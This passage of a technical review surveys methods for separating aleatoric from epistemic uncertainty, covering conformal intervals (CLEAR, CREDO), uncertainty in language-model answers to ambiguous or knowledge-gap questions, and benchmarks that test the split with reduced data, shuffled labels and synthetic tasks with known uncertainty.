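The weighted parts also give a ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty at each input. Azizi and colleagues consider this ratio meaningful when both estimates are reliable apart from their scale. If one estimate is poor, λ shifts weight to the other, which improves the interval but changes what the ratio means.

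A test of the ratio on house prices in Ames, Iowa, varied how many inputs the model had and how many houses it trained on.

| Inputs | Training houses | Weight on noise (γ₁) | λ | Epistemic part / aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 80 | All | 0.13 | 14.45 | 7.72 |
| 80 | Half | 0.09 | 17.97 | 14.09 |
| 80 | A fifth | 0.01 | 100 | 250.5 |

The ratio changes as expected. When the model has two inputs, houses with the same values for both sell at very different prices, and more sales data would not change that. With 80 inputs and fewer houses, the epistemic share of the uncertainty should rise.

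The sizes are harder to believe. Removing houses from the training data can't make prices less noisy, yet the weight on the noise estimate fell from 0.13 to 0.01. Unless the unweighted estimate rose about thirteenfold, CLEAR reported less noise for the same market. In the last row, λ is also at the top of its search range, so the noise estimate had almost no weight.

### CREDO: noise, inflation and slack

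*CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) divides the width of an interval into three parts. It starts with many plausible models drawn from a posterior, each giving its own interval for the patient. Such a set of plausible distributions is called a credal set. CREDO discards the most extreme ends of these intervals, then takes the lowest remaining lower end and the highest remaining upper end. The range between them is called an envelope. CREDO then moves both ends of the envelope by an amount τ (tau), chosen by the same calibration as in CQR.

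Suppose five models give 90% intervals of 3 to 9, 4 to 10, 2 to 9, 4 to 11 and 3 to 10 days, and for simplicity we discard none of them. The intervals average 6.6 days wide, and their envelope runs from 2 to 11 days. If calibration gives τ = 0.5, the final interval runs from 1.5 to 11.5 days, and its width divides as follows.

| Part | Calculation | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Average width of the models' intervals | 6.6 |
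| Epistemic inflation | Width of the envelope − 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Calibration slack | 2τ | 1.0 |
| Total | | 10.0 |

The slack is the same for every patient and corrects on average for the models' errors, including noise estimates that are too low and errors that all the models share. It can also be negative, if the envelope contains more outcomes than needed. With τ = −0.5, the interval would be 8 days wide, but the noise and inflation would still add up to 9, and the table would not show which of them was too large.

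An adaptive version discards fewer of the extreme intervals when an input is far from its nearest neighbours in the training data. This widens the envelope where data are sparse, even if the posterior is too narrow there.

On 12 data sets, both versions reached the target coverage of 90%. The adaptive version's scaled interval score was among the best on nine of them. The researchers also compared the average width of intervals for unusual inputs with that for typical ones. On concrete strength, the adaptive version gave unusual mixtures intervals 15% wider than typical ones, while CQR made them 17% narrower. The adaptive version had the highest ratio of the two widths, or tied for it, on seven of the 12 data sets. On three others, including one about superconductors, CQR's ratio was higher.

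Cabezas and colleagues checked the split by comparing the epistemic share of the width, excluding the slack, for outliers and for the most central tenth of the inputs. The share tended to be higher for outliers, most clearly on six of the data sets, which supports using it to rank inputs. The check doesn't show that 2.4 days of inflation is the right amount, because the true noise in these data sets is unknown. It is also partly circular for the adaptive version, which is designed to widen the envelope away from the data.

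### Good intervals with a wrong split

Calibration checks only whether outcomes fall inside the whole interval, so it can fail to determine how much of the width belongs to each part. The table shows the half-widths that two pairs of weights would give if CLEAR's noise estimate were always twice its epistemic estimate.

| Patient | Noise estimate | Epistemic estimate | γ₁ = 1, γ₂ = 1 | γ₁ = 0.5, γ₂ = 2 |
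|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 4 | 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Complicated | 8 | 4 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 4 + 8 = 12 |

The intervals are identical, so they have the same coverage and pinball loss for any outcomes. But the epistemic share is a third with one pair of weights and two thirds with the other. In practice, estimates of the two parts are rarely exactly proportional, though they can come close because more noise also makes the average harder to learn.

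Adding widths also gives different shares from adding variances. If noise alone requires ±6 days for one patient and ignorance alone requires ±8, and both are normal and independent, the correct interval is ±10 days. CLEAR can match this with γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.5, since 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 10. The same weights also give the correct ±6 days for a patient with noise but no ignorance. For the first patient, the epistemic part is then 40% of the width but 64% of the variance. Azizi and colleagues acknowledge that adding the scaled parts is a structural choice.

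An interval can reach its target coverage while its width reflects the wrong source of uncertainty. Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, forecast a simulated wave with uneven noise. Intervals from a network with dropout contained far too few outcomes. Calibration corrected the coverage, but intervals that followed the dropout estimate widened near the wave's peaks, where the network was more sensitive, which did not match the noise. Intervals from calibrated quantile regression followed the noise and were narrower.

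In a second test, the wave changed shape after training and calibration, and the data had no noise. Quantile regression failed to reach the target with any of the scores Schweizer and colleagues tried. Dropout reached it with scores that used the spread of its predictions, because that spread grew where the network was wrong. The researchers recommend choosing a model whose uncertainty reflects the main source of uncertainty in the application, which requires knowing that source beforehand.

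Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2026), in *ConformaDecompose*, argue that standard conformal prediction doesn't contain enough information to divide the uncertainty of a single prediction. Their method instead gradually gives less weight to calibration cases unlike the one at hand and measures how far the interval shrinks. If a routine patient's interval shrinks from ±3.4 to ±1.5 days, the difference of 1.9 days came from the errors of other kinds of patients. They call this part reducible and epistemic, but the hospital could remove it without any new records by calibrating on similar patients. The remaining ±1.5 days can still contain both noise and model error, which the researchers do not claim to separate.

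## Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge in language models

A language model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. The answers may vary because the question has several right answers, which is aleatoric uncertainty, or because the model lacks the information to answer correctly, which is epistemic uncertainty. They may also vary because the question is vague. A system should look up a missing fact or decline to answer, but ask the user what they mean when the question is vague.

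### Two questions with the same spread

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare two questions about diabetes. The question of which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack has one answer, insulin, while the question of which drug is suitable for type 2 diabetes has several. Suppose we ask a model each question ten times and group the answers that mean the same thing.

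| Question | Answers in ten attempts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes? | Insulin 5, cortisol 3, dopamine 2 | 1.49 bits |
| Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes? | Metformin 5, sulfonylureas 3, DPP-4 inhibitors 2 | 1.49 bits |

The total spread, measured by entropy, is the same for both questions. But the answers to the first question vary because the model lacks the information to identify the hormone. If the true proportions for the second question are also 5 to 3 to 2, the model's answers match them exactly.

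Tomov and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones. The divergence is 1 bit for the first question, because the model gives the only right answer a probability of one half. It is 0 for the second question.

They also prove that no formula based only on the model's answer probabilities can recover this difference. The same probabilities may match the truth exactly, which makes the epistemic uncertainty zero, or the only right answer may be the one the model rates least likely. In the second case, with three possible answers, the model gives the right one a probability of at most a third, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

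The spread is still useful when every question has one right answer. If the answers vary a lot, the model gives no answer a high probability, including the right one. If they hardly vary, a good model is usually right. But if a model wrongly answers "cortisol" ten times out of ten, its answers have no spread. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs Is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a 2026 position paper, argues that most current methods miss such errors because they measure whether answers are consistent, not whether they are correct.

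### Clarifying the question

An ensemble gives the same question to several models. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, instead give several versions of the question to one model. For "Who is the president of this country?", a language model first writes clarifications, such as that the country is the US. The model under test then answers each clarified version, and the total splits into two parts:

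entropy of the averaged answers = mutual information between answer and clarification + average entropy after clarification

The formula has the same form as the entropy split for ensembles, but the two parts swap roles. Disagreement between clarified versions of the question now measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the entropy that remains after clarification estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a question has two equally likely meanings, and the model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 under the first meaning and 0.1 under the second. The two models that disagreed about a tumour gave the same probabilities, but here 0.53 bits are aleatoric and 0.47 are epistemic.

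Hou and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions, some of them ambiguous. When they compared a random ambiguous question with a random clear one, the aleatoric estimate was higher for the ambiguous question 72% of the time. The plain spread of answers was higher for the ambiguous question 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they used the clarifications that came with the data set, the figure for the aleatoric estimate rose to 90%, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the right clarifications.

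The method also assumes that vagueness is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. A request to name one desert animal is clear, but the answers will still vary, and the method would count that variation as epistemic.

### Giving the model a hint

In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting, a method for questions with several right answers. It estimates uncertainty from how well a model's answers withstand misleading information in the prompt. Tomov and colleagues object that the method relies on unrealistic assumptions about how language models behave.

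Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried a related test. The prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. The researchers gave a model a prompt like these, completed with one of its own guesses, then repeated the prompt without the completion. They expected the model to copy the guess if it lacked the fact, but not if it had learned that many continuations were possible.

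With a LLaMA model of 7 billion weights, the test ranked a random epistemic case above a random aleatoric one about 70% of the time, compared with about 55% for the model's original entropy. The test did little better than guessing on Pythia, another family of models. For LLaMA, most of the benefit disappeared without a marker separating the two copies of the prompt.

### Predicting where a larger model would be sure

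Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model in place of the truth to decide which cases were epistemic. They took text from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, and found places where the small model was unsure of the next token (a word or part of a word). They labelled that uncertainty epistemic if the larger model was nearly certain of the next token, and aleatoric if the larger model was about as unsure.

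Their main method trains a simple linear classifier to predict these labels from the small model's internal states, without access to the larger model. When the small and large models were LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion weights, the classifier ranked random pairs correctly 93% of the time. Ranking by the small model's entropy was correct only 54% of the time, because the test compared places where that entropy was similar. After training only on Wikipedia, the classifier ranked 79% of pairs correctly on computer code.

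These results leave out borderline cases. Including them lowered the share of correct labels from about 85% to about 75%. Another weakness is that a fact neither model has learned is labeled aleatoric. The classifier therefore predicts what a particular larger model has learned, which is only part of what the small model could learn.

### How sensitive an answer is to the weights

Training several large language models just to compare them costs too much for most researchers. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, instead estimate how much a model's probabilities would change if its weights were slightly different. If p is the probability of an answer, a small change in the weights changes p by approximately the gradient of p times that change. If the errors in the weights are independent and all have variance s², then

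epistemic variance of p ≈ s² · ‖gradient of p‖²

Nobody knows s², so the researchers leave it out and use the squared length of the gradient. The result has no absolute scale, and they don't compare it between models.

They tracked this estimate and two aleatoric ones while five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights worked through maths and logic problems. The pattern of all three estimates predicted fairly well whether the final answer would be right. On school maths problems, the first 300 tokens were nearly as informative as the whole text. But the epistemic estimate for the final answer was typically lower when the answer was wrong, so a system that selected answers with low estimates would tend to choose wrong ones.

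Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers were closer to what the models had seen in training. The formula may also contribute. For a single token, the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so the estimate tends to be small when the model gives the answer little probability. The experiment had no true epistemic values to settle the question, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't strictly verify their approximations.

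### Questions with known answer distributions

Tomov and colleagues built a test in which the true answer probabilities are approximately known. They took questions with several right answers and counted how often Wikipedia states each answer. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted Elsa 188 times and Anna 91 times, which gives probabilities of 67% and 33%. Counts from two other large collections of text gave similar results.

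They then checked whether existing methods give higher estimates to questions with higher true epistemic uncertainty. The table shows the percentage of question pairs each method ranked correctly, as a range over six models with 8 to 14 billion weights (the ensemble combines three models at a time). Random guessing would get 50%.

| Method | One right answer | Several answers, 468 questions | Several answers, 2,553 questions |
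|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers | 73–91% | 52–59% | 57–67% |
| Iterative prompting | 69–90% | 53–60% | 56–66% |
| Small network reading internal states | 69–80% | 56–64% | 61–62% |
| Mutual information in the ensemble | 85–87% | 50–51% | 58–60% |

Every method did much worse on questions with several right answers, even iterative prompting, which was designed for such questions. On the most ambiguous questions, many methods gave lower uncertainty estimates when the true epistemic uncertainty was higher.

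The definition of epistemic uncertainty may explain some of these low scores. A model that always answers "Elsa" is right every time, which is enough for a user who wants the name of one princess. But its probabilities are far from 67% and 33%, so its epistemic uncertainty on this test is high.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) avoids this problem by accepting any right answer. It uses 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one that asks for any of several right answers, and one too vague to answer. The researchers tested 16 methods of estimating uncertainty on five models by rejecting the answers with the highest uncertainty. A score of 0 means this worked no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 means it rejected wrong answers first.

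The entropy of sampled answers scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer but 0.43 on those with several. Asking the model how likely its answer was to be right scored 0.61 on the first kind and 0.26 on the second. For GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the main test, this second method fell from 0.86 to 0.30. On two of the smaller models, however, some methods did slightly better on questions with several right answers. The paper suggests that these models may have learned only one of the answers, which they repeat.

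Vague questions had the opposite effect on the estimates. The models usually chose one meaning and answered consistently, so the estimated uncertainty was lower than for questions they got wrong. The spread of answers can therefore miss ambiguity altogether, and it isn't always a reliable measure even of total uncertainty. The models asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases, but the prompt told them to give only the answer, which probably discouraged them from asking.

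Knowing whether a question is ambiguous can help even without fully separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that adding this information to an uncertainty estimate improves predictions of the model's errors, for every model and data set tested. Training such a predictor requires questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

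### Evidence from current models

Researchers have tested these methods of splitting uncertainty mainly on older or small models: GPT-3.5 for clarification, LLaMA and Pythia for internal states, and models of up to 8 billion weights for gradients. Outsiders can't apply the last two methods to GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 because OpenAI doesn't give access to the models' internal states or token probabilities. *Why Don't You Know?* includes a limited test of both models, using methods that need only their answers. Performance again fell when questions were vague or had several right answers, which suggests that the problem persists in more capable models.

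*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on simulated cases with known probabilities. In one task, the model reads a description of a manuscript and estimates the chance that a journal will accept it. In another, it estimates the chance that a company will default on its debts. The simulation's rules give the true probabilities, such as 86% for one manuscript and 12.3% for one company. A model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its estimate from the true probability, which equals its avoidable loss.

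With 25 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra had the smallest average error on manuscripts, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the smallest on companies. GPT-5.6 Luna's average error on manuscripts rose from 0.20 natural units with no examples to 0.41 with fifty, but its error on companies fell. Data that should reduce epistemic uncertainty can therefore make a language model's probabilities worse, at least when the data are in the prompt.

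Dai and colleagues asked each model for one probability rather than separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Their test therefore measures the avoidable error, but not whether a current model can detect it.

### When the model can ask for more information

The descriptions in this test omit how original the manuscript is. The resulting uncertainty is aleatoric for a model that sees only the description, but a model that could ask the editor could remove it.

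Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fits interactive systems poorly. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. The uncertainty is aleatoric if the system has only the conversation so far, because it can't be reduced. But it is also epistemic, because the system could reduce it by asking which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues want researchers to study which information is missing and when a system should ask for it. They also want systems to explain in words which answers are possible and why, instead of reporting only numbers.

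They accept that the two terms remain useful in training, particularly for choosing which examples to label, and that a number is more convenient when another program has to act on it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defends the distinction because an ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user, while a missing fact is a reason to search for it or leave the answer to someone else. The paper treats the claim that two numbers may not be enough as a position, not an established result, because none of the agent systems it reviews uses the proposed design. It agrees, however, that agents have other sources of uncertainty that don't fit neatly into either category.

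A system can handle ambiguous questions and missing knowledge differently without settling what to call each kind of uncertainty. For the Harry Potter question, it could answer separately for several countries, as Hou and colleagues' method does. If the dates differ between countries, it should ask the user which country they mean. If its answers for a single country vary, it should look up the date.

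## Testing the split by changing the amount of data and the noise

Researchers can test whether a method separates the two uncertainties by removing training data, which should raise only the epistemic estimate, or by adding wrong labels, which should raise the aleatoric estimate.

In 2017, Kendall and Gal trained their distance and street-scene networks on a quarter, half and all of the images. The epistemic estimates fell as the training sets grew, while the aleatoric estimates showed no steady trend. This was encouraging, but they did not add noise, so they could not tell whether adding it would also change the epistemic estimates.

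### Removing images and shuffling labels

De Jong and colleagues varied both the amount of data and the noise. They first trained classifiers on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data, keeping the proportions of the categories fixed. Then, using the full training set, they randomly swapped the labels of 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. They left the inputs unchanged, so only the link between inputs and labels became noisier.

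The experiments used four data sets: small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), chemical measurements of wines, and recordings of brain activity from people imagining movements. The models used ensembles of ten networks, dropout, or one of two related methods, DropConnect and Flipout. DropConnect switches off single connections instead of whole units. Flipout learns a mean and a spread for each weight in the last layers and draws new weights for each prediction.

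They trained the networks that had less data for more passes, so that the number of updates stayed the same. A network that makes 100 passes through the full training set would make 10,000 passes through 1% of it. In an earlier test on an artificial problem, they had used 100 passes at every size, and the networks with little data were undertrained. Those networks learned too simple a boundary between the categories, and the resulting errors appeared as aleatoric uncertainty in their output.

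With the longer training, the aleatoric estimate usually fell instead when there was less data. A likely reason is that a network that sees the same few images thousands of times memorises them and becomes too confident about new ones. The effect of the amount of data on the aleatoric estimate therefore depends partly on how long the engineer trains the network.

### A score for the separation

Nobody can observe the true uncertainties in these data sets, so de Jong and colleagues use the loss of accuracy as a stand-in. In the first experiment it represents epistemic uncertainty, and in the second it represents aleatoric uncertainty. They calculate how strongly each estimate correlates with the loss of accuracy in each experiment, which gives four correlations. Two of them should be 1 and two should be 0. The score is the average distance from these ideals:

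score = ¼ · ( |r(aleatoric, noise) − 1| + |r(epistemic, data) − 1| + |r(aleatoric, data)| + |r(epistemic, noise)| )

Here r is a correlation, "data" means the experiment with smaller training sets, and "noise" means the one with shuffled labels. A perfect method scores 0. A method that reports total uncertainty as both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty (the Total Uncertainty Trap) has four correlations of about 1 and scores 0.5. A method whose estimates change with neither the amount of data nor the noise also scores 0.5, because its four correlations are 0.

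The table gives the scores, averaged over the four data sets, for two ways of splitting the uncertainty. One is the entropy split. In the other, each network predicts a mean and a noise variance for every category's raw score before converting the raw scores into probabilities.

| Source of models | Variances of raw scores | Entropy split |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| DropConnect | 0.56 | 0.46 |
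| Flipout | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The entropy split did better with every source of models, but its score was still not far below 0.5. Its aleatoric estimate followed the noise closely, with average correlations of 0.86 to 0.97. Its epistemic estimate followed the amount of data, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96, except with DropConnect, where the correlation was 0.41. The score suffered because the two correlations that should be zero were large. Ignoring sign, the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the amount of data averaged 0.50 to 0.87, and the correlation between the epistemic estimate and the noise averaged 0.59 to 0.73.

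De Jong and colleagues name ensembles with the entropy split as the best method, although Flipout has the lowest average in their own table.

The scores in the first column are poor because this method's epistemic estimate rises when the labels become noisier, even if the models all agree. To get the estimate, the method adds random variation to the average raw scores, in proportion to how much the models disagree, and takes the entropy of the resulting probabilities. If all the models agree that a photograph has a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 30% chance of showing a dog, there is no variation to add, but the entropy is still 0.88 bits.

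The score also depends on settings that engineers choose for other reasons, such as the dropout rate. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the score was best when dropout switched off 60% of the units at a time. Accuracy barely fell at rates up to 50%, so de Jong and colleagues suggest 50% as a compromise for this network.

One weakness of the score is that correlations ignore the size of a change. An aleatoric estimate that rises from 0.50 to 0.51 to 0.52 as data are added gets the same penalty as one that rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, though the first would do hardly any harm in practice. The score is also an average over a whole data set, so, as the paper acknowledges, a good score doesn't guarantee that the split is right for a single photograph.

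### ImageNet and pretrained networks

The full test requires training 540 networks for one ensemble method, which takes too much computation when the networks are large. So for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, de Jong and colleagues used four training sizes, four noise levels and an ensemble of three networks, and ran the test once. They had checked on CIFAR-10 that using four steps instead of ten usually changes the score by no more than about 0.05.

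The table shows the two correlations that should be zero, without their signs, for three ways of measuring uncertainty.

| Measure | Aleatoric estimate with data | Epistemic estimate with noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy split | 0.947 | 0.015 | 0.248 |
| Variance between models | 0.953 | 0.635 | 0.407 |
| Comparing every pair of models | 0.953 | 0.687 | 0.419 |

With the entropy split, the epistemic estimate had almost no correlation with label noise (0.015), but the aleatoric estimate changed with the amount of data. The near-zero correlation is less conclusive than it looks because it comes from only four noise levels. An estimate that rises and then falls, such as 1, 2, 2, 1, would also have a correlation of about zero with steadily increasing noise.

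Engineers often adapt a network already trained on a large collection of images instead of training one from scratch, but these pretrained networks separated the two uncertainties worse. On CIFAR-10, a pretrained ensemble scored 0.545 and one trained from scratch scored 0.332, where lower is better. Another table in the paper lists the ensemble trained from scratch at 0.415, which is still better than the pretrained one. By this measure, the pretrained ensemble did no better than a method that reports total uncertainty as both values.

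Pretraining may not be the only cause. The pretrained ensemble had three large networks and the other had ten small ones. All three pretrained networks also started from the same weights, which removes much of the variety that makes an ensemble useful. Their epistemic estimates were very small throughout.

Toure and Stephens found a similar difference in an experiment with label noise. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels at random and divided the percentage change in the epistemic estimate by the percentage change in the aleatoric one. A ratio of 0 means the epistemic estimate did not change with the noise, and a ratio of 1 means both estimates changed by the same percentage. Unlike a correlation, this ratio reflects the size of the change.

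They used Bayesian neural networks with a normal distribution over the weights. When they trained the whole network on the task, the ratio for mutual information was at most 0.04 on both clothing and CIFAR-10. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only a Bayesian last part on CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.83. They attribute the difference to the frozen part, whose features weren't trained with uncertainty in mind. Here too, the two networks differed in design as well as in training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause as cleanly as they say.

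### Should noise leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged?

By the laboratory's formula for n readings, σ²/n, the true epistemic variance rises with the noise. The second experiment counts any response of the epistemic estimate to noise as an error, so its score could penalise an estimate that correctly rises with the noise.

Whether the objection holds depends on how we measure uncertainty. For normal distributions, the mutual information between the next reading and the true average is

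½ · ln(1 + epistemic variance / noise variance)

a formula that Wizgall and colleagues derive in their appendix. With an epistemic variance of σ²/n and a noise variance of σ², this becomes ½ · ln(1 + 1/n). The noise cancels out. For 100 readings, the mutual information is about 0.005 natural units on a precise scale and on a crude one.

The same happens with labels. Suppose a model has seen n = 100 labels for one kind of photograph, and a share p of such photographs truly carry the label "cat". The model's estimate of p has a variance of about p(1 − p)/n. If shuffling lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, the variance rises from 0.0009 to 0.0024. For two categories, the approximation that Toure and Stephens use for mutual information comes to

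variance / (2p(1 − p)) = 1/(2n)

which is again 0.005 for both values of p.

So when the labels become noisier, the epistemic estimate should rise with variances and stay about the same with entropy. The entropy split's correlation of 0.015 on ImageNet is therefore close to correct. The variance measure's correlation of 0.635 may also be correct, and its score of 0.407 may understate its quality. This defense does not apply to the measure that compares every pair of models, which should also stay about the same because it is about twice the mutual information when the models differ only slightly.

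The cancellation holds only while the data outweigh the prior. In the earlier example of a line through the origin, the slope had a prior variance of 1 and the squared inputs added up to 100. Raising σ from 1 to 10 raises the slope's posterior variance from 0.01 to 0.5, but halves the mutual information for a new case with x = 1, from 0.005 to 0.0025. A correct entropy-based estimate should therefore fall when the noise is very heavy. On CIFAR-10, the estimate fell once every label was shuffled, which de Jong and colleagues attribute to the task becoming meaningless.

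### Tasks with known uncertainty

Wizgall and colleagues need no stand-in, because they generated the outcomes for their 13 sets of real inputs themselves. They proceeded as follows.

1. Draw a random curve from a known prior, and treat it as the true pattern.
2. Choose training inputs and give each an outcome, which is the height of the curve plus noise of a known size.
3. Use Bayesian inference with the same prior to find which curves remain plausible after seeing the training data.
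4. Give a method only the training data, and compare its estimates with the known noise and with the uncertainty from step 3.

Step 3 uses the same prior that produced the curve, so its posterior is correct apart from computational error. In a check, the true curve lay in the posterior's central 90% range at about 90% of the test inputs.

They drew curves from Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small neural networks. The noise was constant, rose steadily in one direction, was high in two separate regions, or jumped suddenly. The training inputs either covered the whole range or left out the outermost fifth. Combining these options with 13 data sets gave 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks, each repeated ten times.

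Their main definition of epistemic uncertainty includes the model's own error:

epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible averages + (model's prediction − their mean)²

Suppose the records leave two equally plausible values for a patient's average stay, 8 and 12 days, and a model predicts 7. The plausible averages have a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, and the squared difference between the prediction and that mean is 9, so the epistemic uncertainty is 4 + 9 = 13. An ideal learner with the same records would predict 10, which would remove the 9 but leave the 4.

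They tested 17 methods, from linear regression to ensembles, and checked whether each gave higher estimates to the inputs with higher true uncertainty. The rank correlations, averaged over the data sets, ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two best methods on both were SNGP-Het, the distance-aware network, and VLGP, which uses one Gaussian process for the pattern and a second for the size of the noise. DEUP and evidential networks did worst.

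The ranking of the methods stayed broadly the same across data sets, noise patterns and priors. Methods did better when the true curve suited them. For example, tree-based methods had an average rank of 9.0 when the curve came from decision trees and 12.8 when it did not. But the best and worst methods did not change.

Every method's epistemic estimate matched the variance of the plausible averages better than it matched the full definition. In the hospital example, such an estimate would match the 4 better than the 13. This agrees with the earlier finding that comparing models misses the errors they share, and shows the problem on tasks where the right answer is known.

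The results are little help in judging the size of the estimates, because a method that always reports a tenth of the true epistemic variance would have a rank correlation of 1. Wizgall and colleagues also tuned every method to predict the outcomes well, which rewards getting the total uncertainty right even if the split is wrong. All the tasks had inputs from tables and numerical outcomes, so the ranking may not carry over to photographs.

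### How closely the two estimates should agree

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested many methods and found that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were nearly interchangeable. According to de Jong and colleagues, the correlations between the two were at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.78 on ImageNet. Many researchers have cited these figures as evidence that the separation fails.

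A high correlation between the estimates is a fault only if the true uncertainties are less correlated. The 2024 benchmark had no true values to compare with, but the 312 tasks do. In those tasks, the noise and the variance of the plausible averages had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The table compares this figure with the correlation between each method's two estimates.

| Source of the two values | Rank correlation |
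|---|---|
| True uncertainties | 0.42 |
| Ensemble | 0.36 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 |
| VLGP | 0.51 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 |
| Evidential version of boosted trees | 1.00 |

Most methods come fairly close to the truth. The exception is the evidential version of boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees one after another. It estimates epistemic uncertainty by dividing its aleatoric estimate by ν, the number of virtual observations, and here the division hardly changed how the inputs ranked by uncertainty.

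If epistemic uncertainty includes the model's error, the true correlation is lower, between 0.14 and 0.31 depending on the method. All the methods in the table then look too correlated. Wizgall and colleagues, including Mucsányi, conclude that the problem is less severe than the earlier benchmark suggested, at least when epistemic uncertainty means only the variance.

Pretraining may explain part of the difference. De Jong and colleagues note that the benchmark used a pretrained model for ImageNet, and Toure and Stephens also suspect that the way the networks were trained contributed to the high correlations. But pretraining can't explain the result on CIFAR-10, where the benchmark used a model trained from scratch. We also don't know the true correlation for photographs, so we can't use figures from tabular data to judge whether 0.88 is too high.

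A realistic correlation doesn't make the estimates accurate either, because a method could reproduce the 0.42 exactly and still rank the inputs in the wrong order. In the tests, the methods with the most realistic correlations often didn't rank the inputs best.

### Spotting unfamiliar data

Many researchers test epistemic estimates by giving a model data unlike anything it was trained on and checking whether the epistemic estimate is higher than for familiar data. They leave the training set's size and noise unchanged. The aleatoric estimate should not help distinguish unfamiliar data from familiar data, since a model has no way to learn how noisy unfamiliar data are.

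De Jong and colleagues tested the split by leaving one category out of the training data at a time. With ensembles and the entropy split on CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimate was higher for a random unfamiliar photograph than for a random familiar one 70% of the time. The aleatoric estimate was higher 69% of the time, when they had expected about 50%. On average over the four data sets, the aleatoric estimate was at least as good as the epistemic one at separating unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones, for all four sources of models. They attribute this to feature collapse and excluded the test from their score.

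Another difficulty arose when Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and tested them on red ones. Red wines are so different chemically that a simple measure of distance from the training data, with no model, is higher for the red wine than for the white 98% of the time. On this easy version, the methods ranked in nearly the same order as on the tasks with known uncertainty, with an agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.5 means unrelated.

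In a comparison of only red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the agreement fell to between 0.49 and 0.64, depending on how epistemic uncertainty was defined. Ensembles now outperformed SNGP-Het and VLGP. For the tasks whose curves came from Gaussian processes, the true variance was known exactly and was typically 36% higher for the red wines, so a good epistemic estimate should also have been higher for them.

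The ensemble's estimate rose by 49% and VLGP's by only 5%, while SNGP-Het's fell by 15%. Among the white wines, however, the estimates from VLGP and SNGP-Het followed the true variance much more closely than the ensemble's did, even after allowing for distance. So which method does best depends on which unfamiliar data the researchers choose.

Even a perfect epistemic estimate would do poorly on the harder version, because the true variance was higher for the red wine only 64% of the time. The ensemble's estimate was higher for the red wine about as often. A classifier trained to tell red wines from white ones was right 95% of the time. Recognising unfamiliar data and measuring epistemic uncertainty are different tasks, and a method can be good at only one of them. The evidence comes from a single pair of data sets, with only 134 wines of each colour in the harder version.

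Separating the uncertainties did help on the easy version. For a neural network with a Laplace approximation and spectral normalization, the epistemic estimate was higher for the red wine 98% of the time, while the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric estimates was higher only 74% of the time. On the photographs, by contrast, the aleatoric estimate alone did about as well as the epistemic one. The difference may be because the noise in the wine tasks was unrelated to how unfamiliar a wine was.

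### When doctors disagree about an image

Shuffled labels are artificial noise. Every photograph has the same chance of a wrong label, so a network can learn the noise as a single number, whereas real noise is concentrated in ambiguous cases. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to ValUES, a 2024 benchmark that flipped labels at random in street scenes. They point out that a simple hand-written rule could reproduce such noise perfectly.

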